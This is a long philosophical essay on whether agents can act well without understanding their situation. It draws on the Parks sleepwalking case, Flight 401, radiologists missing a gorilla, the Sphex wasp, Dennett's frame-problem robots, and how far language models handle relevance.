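Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, got up from the sofa where he had fallen asleep and drove about 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' house. He let himself in with a key, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. He had cut through tendons in his hands and seemed to feel no pain.

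Parks had been on good terms with his in-laws and had no apparent motive. He had stolen from his employer to pay gambling debts, he had been sleeping badly, and sleepwalking ran in his family. Medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdicts.

The appeal depended on the kind of automatism. If a "disease of the mind" had caused it, the right verdict would have been not guilty by reason of insanity, and the authorities could have detained him. The Court held that the medical evidence in this case entitled him to a full acquittal. It left open whether different evidence might show that a disease of the mind had caused another sleepwalker's automatism.

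The Parks case is less useful to philosophers than its fame suggests. The jury needed only a reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily to acquit him, so the verdict does not establish that he was asleep. Nobody watched him drive either, so we know that he arrived but not how well he drove.

In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described three patients who could carry on with what they were doing during a seizure. One, a piano student, would pause briefly, which his mother recognised as the start of an attack, and then go on playing with considerable dexterity. Another kept walking home through busy streets and later could not remember part of the journey. The third would go on driving, and might discover afterwards that he had gone through one or more red lights.

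The driver could still steer, but he lost other parts of driving, such as stopping at red lights, so he was not doing a whole task well in ignorance of the larger situation. The pianist comes closer to doing that, because a practised piece requires much less response to anything outside it. He is also an awkward case for McDowell, who thinks that an expert acting without deliberation could still give her reasons if asked. McDowell could answer that the pianist's playing during a seizure was a remnant of his skill, without the understanding that normally goes with it. That may be right, but McDowell would then have to concede that quite a lot of the playing can go on without the understanding.

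Under Davidson's test, opening a door was Parks's action if he meant to open it, even if he had no idea whose door it was or why he wanted it open. If he had no intention at all, he was no more an agent than the officer whom a wave throws against the button. The verdict does not settle whether he had an intention, because a court can excuse a man who had some fragmentary intention but no effective control over what he was doing.

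### What consciousness adds

The philosopher Neil Levy uses such cases to argue that consciousness matters to responsibility. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he draws on the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, including those for memory, planning and evaluation. If I consciously intend to do something, my intention is exposed to my other beliefs and values, and a conflict can stop me. Levy argues that in a sleepwalker, familiar sights trigger practised routines without that exposure. Parks knew who his wife's parents were and had no wish to hurt them, but neither fact could interrupt what he was doing.

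Levy concludes that such behaviour does not express the person's values, because those values could not shape it, and that the person lacks the control that would make him responsible. He thinks we are responsible for an action only if we are conscious of the facts that give it its moral importance. His account gives a possible mechanism for the third part of grasping a situation, being able to let the facts change what one does. A fact stored in the brain does not affect the action if the systems guiding the hands cannot use it.

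Critics reply that people's values shape much unconscious behaviour. Angela Smith, an American philosopher, discusses someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. Forgetting may show that the friend matters less to that person than she should, though nobody consciously decides to forget. Similarly, a parent may sleep through traffic and wake at a baby's faint cry. Something in the sleeping parent's brain is comparing sounds with what the parent cares about.

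Levy can accept the second example without giving up much, because the sleeping parent is sensitive to one important sound but might sleep through a smell of gas. He only needs to claim that consciousness makes a much wider range of beliefs and values available to check an action. But then unconscious behaviour can also be checked to some extent, and he has to say how much checking is needed for a person to be responsible.

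It is also uncertain whether sleepwalkers are unconscious. In a 2009 study, Delphine Oudiette and colleagues interviewed adults who sleepwalked or had night terrors, and most recalled dreamlike experiences during at least one episode. A man who attacks his wife while dreaming that he is fighting off an intruder might be applying his values to a situation that doesn't exist. Aristotle's excuse of ignorance would still cover him, because he didn't know whom he was hitting, and Levy's argument would not be needed to excuse him. Parks remembered too little for anyone to say whether he was dreaming.

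### How clean is the separation?

Most of these patients fail to act on what they understand. This is clearest in goal neglect, in LG, and in the man who dealt cards when he had been given another task. It is also the most likely explanation for the errors of Shallice and Burgess's patients, although Tranel and colleagues recorded some errors in the mall that came from misunderstanding a task. Lhermitte's patients may instead have misunderstood what the doctor wanted. EVR's case could resemble theirs, LG's, or that of the cook who never connected two remarks.

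Automatism is most like that cook's failure to put facts together. But the cook only needed to be asked "who is this for?", and a sleepwalker may not be able to take in a question. None of these conditions clearly shows someone misreading the facts because he is absorbed in a task, as Colonel Nicholson did. The patients who stayed too long on one task come closest, but they seem to have lost track of the other tasks without forming a false belief about them.

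The separation between doing the parts and managing the whole looks clearest in single patients, partly because researchers choose to write about patients who show it well. It is less clear in groups. In Iowa, IQ did not correlate with performance on the errands, but card sorting and another standard test of frontal-lobe function accounted for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation on some measures. In Duncan and colleagues' volunteers, rule-following improved steadily with intelligence, with no point at which neglect suddenly appeared.

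The separation between doing tasks and seeing what they are part of is therefore a matter of degree. The evidence supports the claim that a person's performance on each part can be a poor guide to how they will manage the whole, but not the stronger claim that the brain has two independent systems for these abilities. An examiner who had given Shallice and Burgess's patients one errand at a time would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

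## How do experts lose track of the situation while performing well?

Healthy people with years of experience can also carry on capably with one part of a job while the rest of it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for this mostly among pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors, whose situation keeps changing while they deal with it. They call what the expert loses *situation awareness*. (AI researchers use nearly the same phrase for something else, a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it.)

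### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the most widely used account of situation awareness in 1995. She defined it as perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), understanding what they mean (level 2) and projecting what will come next (level 3). A pilot might read 900 feet on her altimeter, understand that this is far below her assigned height, and foresee that she will hit the ground within a minute.

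Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, applied Endsley's list of what can go wrong at each level to reports from German hospitals. At level 1, the information may be missing or hard to detect, or the person may overlook, misread or forget it. At level 2, the person may misunderstand how something works, or assume that a value is what it usually is. At level 3, the person understands the present situation but misjudges how it will develop. In one report, an anaesthetist connected a syringe he thought contained a strong painkiller. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, so he deepened the anaesthesia, but this didn't help. Then the nurse came back and asked whether he had added the drug to the syringe. His response suited the situation he thought he was in, and Schulz and colleagues classed his mistake as level 2.

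Endsley treats awareness as separate from deciding and acting, so someone can have all three of her levels of awareness and still lack a grasp of the whole. For example, the cook who pours the peanut sauce from habit lacks this grasp even though his situation awareness is intact.

Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness. A researcher stops a simulation at a moment the pilot can't predict, blanks the displays and asks her questions at each level of awareness, such as how high she is, whether another aircraft is too close and which one will be too close soon. The researcher then compares her answers with the simulator's record, so a pilot can score badly on a flight that would have ended safely.

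Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, asked twenty air traffic controllers similar questions at two points in replays of real control errors. Those controllers were only watching, and someone directing the traffic might have known more. SAGAT also tests what people remember with the screens dark, and a pilot may not bother to remember a number she can look up at any time. In Endsley's own tests, pilots could still answer well several minutes after a freeze, and the freezes did not noticeably change how they flew.

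### Flight 401

Eastern Air Lines flight 401 left New York for Miami on the evening of 29 December 1972 with 176 people aboard. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, was four months into service and carried a new kind of flight recorder, so investigators could reconstruct the flight almost second by second. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published their account in *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). The captain had flown 29,700 hours, the first officer 5,800 and the second officer 15,700, but none had flown much more than 300 in this type of aircraft.

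As the crew prepared to land, the green light that should have shown the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The captain raised and lowered the landing gear again, but the light stayed off. At 23:34 the crew told the tower they would have to circle. They climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot.

The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, but it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the second officer into a bay under the cockpit floor to check the wheel through an optical sight. This was a sensible approach, though they did not carry it out perfectly. Investigators found the lens assembly stuck at a right angle to its proper position.

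At 23:37:24, about when the captain was telling the second officer to go below, the aircraft dipped and lost 100 feet. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed on the control wheel as he turned to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds was enough to switch off the autopilot's altitude hold, leaving the autopilot to hold only the angle of the nose. Someone corrected the dip about half a minute later, but nobody seems to have realised that the altitude hold was off. Two minutes after the dip, one or both pilots began to reduce power, probably because the aircraft was going faster than they wanted, and it started to descend.

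At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it, and the captain and first officer went on discussing the lens. The second officer put his head up through the floor to say it was too dark to see anything. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help him.

A controller in Miami then noticed that his radar showed the flight at 900 feet. At 23:41:40 he asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew said they would like to come back, and started to turn. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." "What?" said the captain. The first officer asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" and the captain said, "Hey, what's happening here?" About five seconds later they flew into the swamp. The crash killed 101 people. Both bulbs in the light had burned out, and the NTSB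 found nothing else wrong with the aircraft.

The pilots seem to have gone wrong first at level 2. From 23:37:24 they apparently believed that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. (FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the aviation regulator, blames an "autopilot disconnection", but according to the NTSB the autopilot was still on, in a mode the pilots hardly knew because the airline's rules did not let them use it.) From about 23:39:30, when the descent began, they failed at level 1, since the altimeters were working and neither man looked at them until the last few seconds. The first mistake helps to explain the second, because a pilot who thinks the autopilot is holding his altitude has less reason to check it.

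The second officer, under the floor, had no altimeter. The controller perceived the altitude but didn't take it to mean that the aircraft was in danger, so he failed at level 2. His equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three radar sweeps, and the crew had sounded normal when they answered him.

Like the cook who misread the order slip, the pilots were absorbed in a task, but they hadn't explained away the altimeter reading and had no answer ready when the first officer raised it. Like the cook whom nobody told about the allergy, they needed only the information. A controller saying "I have you at 900 feet" would probably have been enough, and the NTSB asked the regulator to consider procedures for controllers to help crews this way.

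### Counting the errors

In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley tried to find out which level of situation awareness fails most often by classifying errors in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database where pilots and controllers confidentially report their own mistakes. About three-quarters of the errors were failures to perceive something. The most common single problem, about a third of all the errors, was not looking at available information. Schulz and colleagues had two experts classify 200 anaesthesia and intensive care reports, and found an error of situation awareness in 163 of them. The percentages below are shares of the errors in each study.

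| Level | Aviation | Anaesthesia and intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | 76% | 47% |
| 2. Understanding | 20% | 39% |
| 3. Projecting | 3% | 15% |

These figures are probably weaker evidence of how experts fail than they seem. The American reporting system gives people who report a mistake some immunity from penalties, and *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* points out that people are less likely to report incidents for which they don't need immunity. They also can't report errors they never discovered, so the database leaves out pilots who missed something and still landed safely.

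The levels are also hard to tell apart. The two German experts agreed in 90% of cases on whether an error of awareness had occurred, but in only 67% on its level. When related errors occurred at several levels, they recorded only the lowest one. Under that rule, the flight 401 accident would be recorded only as a failure to perceive, leaving out the pilots' misunderstanding of the autopilot.

### The gorilla in the scan

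Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides in advance what people can notice. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. The scans had 100 to 500 images each and averaged about ten nodules. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last scan also had a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images with the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

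The radiologists performed well compared with a group of novices. They found just over half of the nodules, while the novices found about an eighth. None of the novices noticed the gorilla either.

Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. Missing a gorilla may still count against a radiologist, even though she has no duty to look for one, because checking the rest of the scan is part of her job. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists are trained to detect problems other than the one they were asked about, and usually have to report them.

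Doctors also miss real problems on scans. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a 15-centimetre piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for twelve years, although doctors had several chances to see it on X-rays and CT scans. It also reports a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists reading the scans routinely missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. The lesions were equally visible to both groups.

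Hults and colleagues do not think such cases prove inattentional blindness. A radiologist may half expect to find a lesion and still miss it because lesions are rare, or may stop searching once she has found something else. Many of the medical experiments they reviewed fail to rule out these other explanations. One experiment put gorillas in three X-rays, so anyone who spotted the first would have been expecting the others. The cause of an error makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for deciding what to do about such errors.

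Greater expertise seems to do little to help people notice unexpected objects. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction of the difference varies between studies. In a simulated traffic stop, about a third of experienced police officers overlooked a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. That would fit Shepherd's idea that expert skill brings some insensitivity with it, but the combined evidence doesn't show that this happens generally.

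Hults and colleagues also cite an analysis of 74 samples in which scores on tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Goal neglect, in which a person ignores a rule he can state, was by contrast much more common in people with low fluid intelligence. So missing the gorilla and neglecting a goal are probably different kinds of failure. Hiring more intelligent radiologists may not prevent the first kind, but a hospital could ask a second person to read the scan for a different purpose.

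### Tunnelling and pressing on

A head-up display projects instrument readings onto glass in front of a pilot, so she can read them while looking at the runway. Richard Haines, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues tested one around 1980 with eight airline pilots in a flight simulator. On one approach they put another aircraft on the runway. Two pilots using the display did not see it and carried on with the landing, and one of them could hardly believe the recording afterwards. With only eight pilots, the true rate of such misses could be anything from a few per cent to well over half. Stephen Fadden, Patricia Ververs and Christopher Wickens found some support for the result when they reviewed later experiments in 1998. Such displays generally helped pilots stay on their flight path, but could make them slower to notice something unexpected when landing.

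Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, and Amy Alexander defined *attentional tunnelling* in 2009 as keeping one's attention on a source of information, an explanation or a goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected cost of neglecting everything else. By this definition, concentrating hard isn't tunnelling if there is little else to worry about. The definition also lets us criticise the pilots of flight 401 without appealing to the fact that they crashed. A glance at an altimeter takes about a second, and losing track of one's altitude at night at 2,000 feet can be fatal. The airline's training already required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times.

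Haines's two pilots may not have tunnelled in this sense, since they were looking towards the runway and could have missed the aircraft in a brief lapse of attention. The crew of flight 401 had about four minutes to notice they were losing altitude. As they worked on the light, they kept finding other things to try, such as turning the lens or sending a second man below, while the only altitude warning was a half-second chime.

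A crew can also notice mounting reasons to abandon a plan and continue with it anyway, which is called *plan continuation*. Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, and her colleagues re-examined 37 American airline accidents in which crews had made serious errors. About three-quarters of the crews' faulty tactical decisions were to continue with the original plan, such as landing in worsening weather. She suggested that the evidence for changing a plan is often ambiguous and arrives gradually, while the reasons for continuing, such as the schedule and the passengers, are clear from the start.

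In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared radar records of storms near Dallas with the paths of arriving aircraft that had not crashed. In about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters, the pilots flew into the storm. They were more likely to do so close to the airport, after dark, behind another aircraft or when they were running more than fifteen minutes late. Almost all flights that enter storms land safely. A pilot who flies into a storm expecting to land safely is therefore usually right, and each safe landing gives her more reason to expect the next.

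Airline crews need the stability that Bratman saw in plans, but a plan also affects how people interpret what they see. A pilot determined to land may treat a shift in the wind as something to correct for, when it should make her reconsider landing. She is closer to Colonel Nicholson than to the crew of flight 401, because she notices the shift but uses it only to decide how to land.

### Is it only hindsight?

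Some researchers think "loss of situation awareness" explains none of this. John Flach, an American psychologist, warned in 1995 that the explanation could easily become circular. We say that a crew flew into the ground because they had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that they had lost it.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended this criticism in 2004. They called situation awareness and complacency folk models, meaning familiar labels that people substitute for explanations, and argued that such labels are too vague for any evidence to refute. Dekker has also stressed that an investigator knows which of hundreds of readings turned out to matter, while the crew had to work that out as they went along. Saying that the crew lost awareness then means only that they didn't know what the investigator knows now.

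Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from the outcome. An aircraft has a definite altitude, for example, and a pilot's belief about it is either right or wrong. She may be right and still choose badly, or be wrong without any harm resulting. Endsley made a similar distinction in a 2015 reply to her critics. She also denied that her model has people mechanically collect data, then interpret it, then predict. In her view, people's goals and expectations influence what they look at, and they often rely on assumptions about things they have not perceived.

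The reply works for SAGAT, in which researchers choose the questions before anyone has made a mistake. It is weaker for incident reports, because Schulz and colleagues' experts started from the action that had gone wrong and then asked whether poor awareness had caused it. Flach and Dekker object to this procedure.

Flight 401 is an unusual accident because the first officer's question, "We're still at two thousand, right?", is nearly an answer to a freeze probe. The cockpit recorder picked it up five seconds before the crash, so we don't have to infer from the crash itself that he was wrong about his altitude. To explain why he was wrong, we need the push on the control wheel, the unfamiliar autopilot mode, the dark, and the fact that no one was assigned to watch the instruments. An investigator who concluded only that the crew "lost situation awareness" would have left out these details,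 which are the ones that could help the next crew.

SAGAT can also miss gaps in a person's awareness, because researchers can ask only about things they have thought of. A researcher testing radiologists would have had no reason to ask about a gorilla. Someone could therefore answer every question correctly and still not know the one fact that should make her stop.

### Awareness shared between people and instruments

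Neville Stanton, a British human factors researcher, and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that situation awareness can belong to a whole system of people and instruments. Each person needs to know only what bears on their own job, and the system works if the right information gets to the right person at the right time. On this view, it is a mistake to ask only what the captain was aware of.

This describes flight 401 rather well. The altimeters registered the descent, and a computer in Miami displayed the altitude, which the controller read. But the information did not reach the two men who could pull the aircraft up. The controller had the last good chance to tell them when he asked his friendly question, and he did not mention the altitude.

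Endsley answers that instruments carry information but are not aware of anything. She seems right about the word "aware". If the altimeters were aware that the aircraft was sinking, then something in the cockpit was aware of it throughout, which is a strange description of a crew taken by surprise. We can keep Stanton's advice about where to look for the fault without accepting that an altimeter is aware. The adjusted meters at Y-12 were not aware of the uranium's purity either, and they worked only because somebody had understood it beforehand.

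### Losing the situation and remaining an agent

Nobody concludes that the pilots of flight 401 weren't agents, or that a radiologist stops being one during the few seconds when she misses a gorilla in a scan. So temporarily losing track of the situation cannot by itself disqualify anything from being an agent.

If the NTSB was right that one of the pilots pulled back the throttles on purpose to slow down, then on Davidson's test he was also the agent of the descent, though he did not bring the aircraft down intentionally. The man who said "We did something to the altitude" had just discovered that they were descending, and he accurately reported it as something they had done.

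Someone might object that we are confident about the pilots only because of everything else they could do. They had spent thousands of hours keeping aircraft at the right height. Once the first officer noticed the altitude, he forgot about the light within two seconds. The radiologists could see the gorilla when the experimenters pointed it out. All of them could take in the larger situation, but something had interrupted that ability.

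The objection is good, and it limits the argument's scope. Suppose something could change a light bulb better than the first officer, but had never been able to understand an altitude, however plainly someone announced it. We can't tell from flight 401 whether it would be an agent.

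## How much can an animal or a machine do without understanding?

The pilots of flight 401 lost track of a situation they were able to understand. An insect may do its work well without ever understanding what the work is for, and for decades philosophers' favourite example of this was a wasp.

### The wasp at the burrow

A female *Sphex* wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance as food for her young. She leaves it there while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in.

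In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the wasp anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. H. G. Wells and two co-authors retold it in 1931, and the engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken it from them for a 1963 book on the brain. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then made Wooldridge's version famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that the wasp appears to have no conception of the overall goal of her actions.

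But Fabre had also tried his trick on a second colony, where the wasps fell for it two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. The 1931 book mentioned an American wasp that did the same, and Wooldridge left her out. Other people who moved the prey of digger wasps, including George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, got varied results:

| Experimenter | How often the wasps went back to check |
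|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Forty times in one colony, two or three in another |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | Four to seven times (one wasp, on three days) |
| Baerends, 1941 | Up to twenty times |
| Teschner, 1959 | Up to twenty times in one species, three or four in another |
| Brockmann, 1985 | All fifteen times for 12 of 31 wasps |

Ten of Brockmann's other wasps pulled the prey in from a new position at some point, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Long repetition does happen, then, but many wasps break out of it. It may also be less stupid than it looks. Brockmann thought that going back in protects against prey getting stuck in the burrow, and Teschner pointed out that some wasps go inside to turn round.

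Baerends found that a related wasp looks after several nests at once. She inspects a nest before she hunts for it, and the number of caterpillars she brings depends on how big the larva is and how much food it has left. A wasp could do all this without any idea that the larva will become another wasp, so Carruthers may be right about the goal, even though the anecdote is a poor argument for his view. Like Gladys Evans at her control panel, the wasp responds to the circumstances that affect her task, but Evans later learned from a newspaper what her task was for, and the wasp will never find out.

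Keijzer hypothesizes that people keep repeating the story partly because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely, and we stop seeing a thing as an agent when someone else controls it. If he is right, we should be careful about that reaction, because a magician can control where a whole audience looks, and the people in it are still agents.

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described a similar case in 1938. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway, she keeps drawing her bill towards the nest but stops making the small sideways movements that had kept the egg from rolling off. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the egg guides the sideways movements but only triggers the pull, which then runs to its end.

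*Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, casts some doubt on that inference. It models a system that continually corrects its movements to control something, and this system also keeps moving when the thing it was controlling suddenly disappears. Carrying on without the egg is therefore weak evidence of a fixed programme, though the simulation doesn't show how geese work.

### Competence before comprehension

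Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that competence comes before comprehension. Natural selection produced wings and eyes without understanding anything, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. A plover can lead a fox away from its chicks by dragging its wing as if it were broken. The display has a good reason, but Dennett thought the reason need not be in the bird's mind. He also used the secret work at Oak Ridge as an example.

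Dennett thought that comprehension is real, but that it is made of competences and comes in degrees. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" may know that her father helps sick people but not that he had to pass exams. She doesn't have to learn any one particular fact before she understands the sentence. She understands it better as she becomes able to do more with it, such as answering questions and drawing conclusions.

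One objection is that some competences require understanding. To help any puzzled student with a proof, a teacher has to see what that student is missing, and it is hard to imagine her doing this without understanding the proof. Dennett had accepted something similar in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He noted that programs built on stereotyped situations work well until something unexpected happens, and then behave like insects whose instincts have misled them. People have a "deeper understanding to fall back on", and he thought a machine would probably need some of it to learn quickly and gracefully.

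Dennett can reply that the teacher's understanding consists of many smaller competences, none of which requires understanding the proof. This preserves his claim that competence comes before understanding. But it also means that anything with all the teacher's competences would understand the proof, so we cannot conclude from his slogan that a machine could do everything she does and understand nothing.

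In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. It seems to understand nothing, yet it would talk as well as we do. But if a person could make any of a thousand remarks at each turn, a table covering only ten turns would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies, far more than all the computers in the world could store. A machine that we could build has to produce good replies from much less, by combining stored knowledge in new ways. It then has to find the right knowledge at the right time, which has turned out to be hard.

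### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduced this problem with a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. R1 is like the cook who remembered both remarks about Mrs Hall and never put them together.

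The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after the robot begins proving that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of those it must ignore, until the bomb goes off.

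More knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything its action might cause, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make a noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to notice that the probability about the bomb is the one that matters.

Dennett used the name *frame problem* more broadly than John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, the computer scientists who introduced it in 1969. Their problem was about logic. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. If it paints a chair blue and then moves it into the garden, it can prove that the chair is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Someone has to add that rule, and a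 similar one for almost every pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that makes nearly 100,000 rules.

A single rule that things stay the same unless there is reason to think otherwise would be better. But in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion, so researchers had to invent logics in which it can. These logics had their own problems. In a well-known example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. One early method could not determine whether the man died or the gun had unloaded itself during the wait, since either way one thing had changed unexpectedly. Researchers eventually found workable answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the logical problem as more or less solved. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the philosophers' versions as only superficially related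 to the logical one.

### Which facts matter?

The philosophers' versions are about relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. The robot therefore cannot use the same list of relevant facts for every job.

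Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, argued that in principle anything might turn out to be relevant, so no list could be long enough. He said the robot, like Hamlet, has trouble knowing when to stop thinking. Hubert Dreyfus, who held that experts respond to a situation without deliberating, argued that the robot faces an infinite regress. To know which facts matter, it must recognise what kind of situation it is in. It can do that only by picking out the situation's relevant features, and to know which features are relevant it must recognise some wider situation.

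Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, was less worried. He pointed out that most programs update only what an action obviously changes. A robot built that way might move a cup and lose track of the spoon in it, but people make mistakes like that too. Fodor answered that saying we stop checking for changes somewhere does not explain how we stop at a sensible place. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of searching for them together.

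Both seem partly right. The pilots of flight 401 show that a thinking creature need not always notice what matters, so no machine should have to meet that standard. But people notice what matters far too often for it to be luck, and McDermott's strategy does not explain how.

### Have language models solved it?

A language model has no list of sentences to update, so it does not face the logical problem in its original form. To produce the next word, a typical model calculates how much each earlier piece of text should contribute, using numbers adjusted during training. In a way it does what defeated R2D1, since it gives some weight to all the text it is given, but it does this in a moment and keeps no record of what it has ignored. If we describe the wagon to a good current model, it will point out that the bomb is coming too.

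That is real progress, but it may show less than it seems to. Dennett's story is widely available online, so the model was probably trained on it. A written description also leaves out nearly everything in the room. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models on the frame problem with a prompt in ordinary language. Anyone who writes such a prompt has to decide which facts to mention, which is part of what the robots could not do.

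*Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a new version of the problem, the "prediction frame problem", in which a model is limited to its original training data while people keep using words in new contexts and for new purposes. This now seems too strong as a claim about what models can do, because a user can invent a word in a prompt and a model will use it correctly. But the model itself doesn't change, and the definition will be gone in the next conversation unless someone saves it.

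*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes up Dreyfus's criticism. It argues that models make things up because they imitate the connections between words without the moods, cares and limited time to live that make things matter to people. This might explain why nothing matters to a model, but not why models so often pick out the facts that matter to us.

*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that systems learn what is relevant by acting in a physical or abstract environment and getting feedback. This avoids Dreyfus's regress, since nobody has to write down what is relevant to what. But a system can learn from feedback only about facts that affected the feedback. If no battery in training ever shared a wagon with a bomb, a system that practiced fetching batteries would not learn to check the wagon for one.

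A model that has all the facts may still need help selecting among them. *Realize What Matters* (2026) offers principles for organising very large amounts of text, based on a theory of how people manage with limited memory. According to this theory, what is relevant depends on what we are trying to do, and we find it out by continuing to interact with our surroundings. This is sensible advice for getting a task done, but it could fail when the important fact is a reason not to do the task. A system that keeps only what helps it fetch the battery might discard that fact.

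So language models avoid the logical problem, and they have gone a long way towards solving the problem of relevance for facts already in the text. The remaining difficulty lies in training them and in selecting the facts they are given.

### The same movements or the same action

Harry Collins, a sociologist, and Martin Kusch, a philosopher, thought that machines with no place in human society would remain unable to perform some actions. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they distinguished two kinds of action. A *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute, is one that people are content to perform with the same behaviour each time. Anything that copies the behaviour well enough will seem to an observer to have reproduced the action. A *polimorphic* action, such as greeting someone, takes different forms depending on the social situation. If I say "Good morning, how are you?" to a colleague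 in the same way five times in an hour, by the fifth time I am making a joke or being rude. To greet people properly, I have to understand how our society works.

Collins and Kusch drew actions as trees, in which a person performs the action at the top by performing the ones on the branches below. Both kinds of action can occur in the same tree. Suppose our cook is looking after a regular guest. To do that he makes her a meal, and to make the meal he weighs ingredients and stirs a sauce at a steady heat. A machine could take over the weighing and stirring. But looking after the guest might mean making her favourite dish, or leaving her alone because she has just had bad news, and no fixed behaviour will do for both.

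Behaviour can be flexible without being guided by what anyone would find appropriate. Evans moved her knobs differently from one minute to the next, but her adjustments depended only on the needles. A machine with the right feedback could presumably have done the same.

Language models are a harder case for Collins and Kusch. A model can write a letter of condolence to a close friend and a quite different one to a business partner, with no experience of funerals. Collins later argued, with Robert Evans, that a person can learn to talk like an expert by talking with experts enough, without ever doing the work. If people can learn that much through language, perhaps a model can too. Collins would answer that those people lived among the experts, while a model has only written records of such conversations. Models seem to have learned more from those records than he expected. Still, writing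 a suitable letter is only one part of a larger action, and someone who has been told to write it does not have to decide whether the family would want to hear from him.

### The least an agent needs

Many philosophers think that most animals can act even though they don't understand practices such as funerals. Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a spider walking across the ground. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider is no longer walking. Frankfurt explained that the spider guides its legs when it walks but not when the boy pulls them, and that it can guide them without having any thoughts about them.

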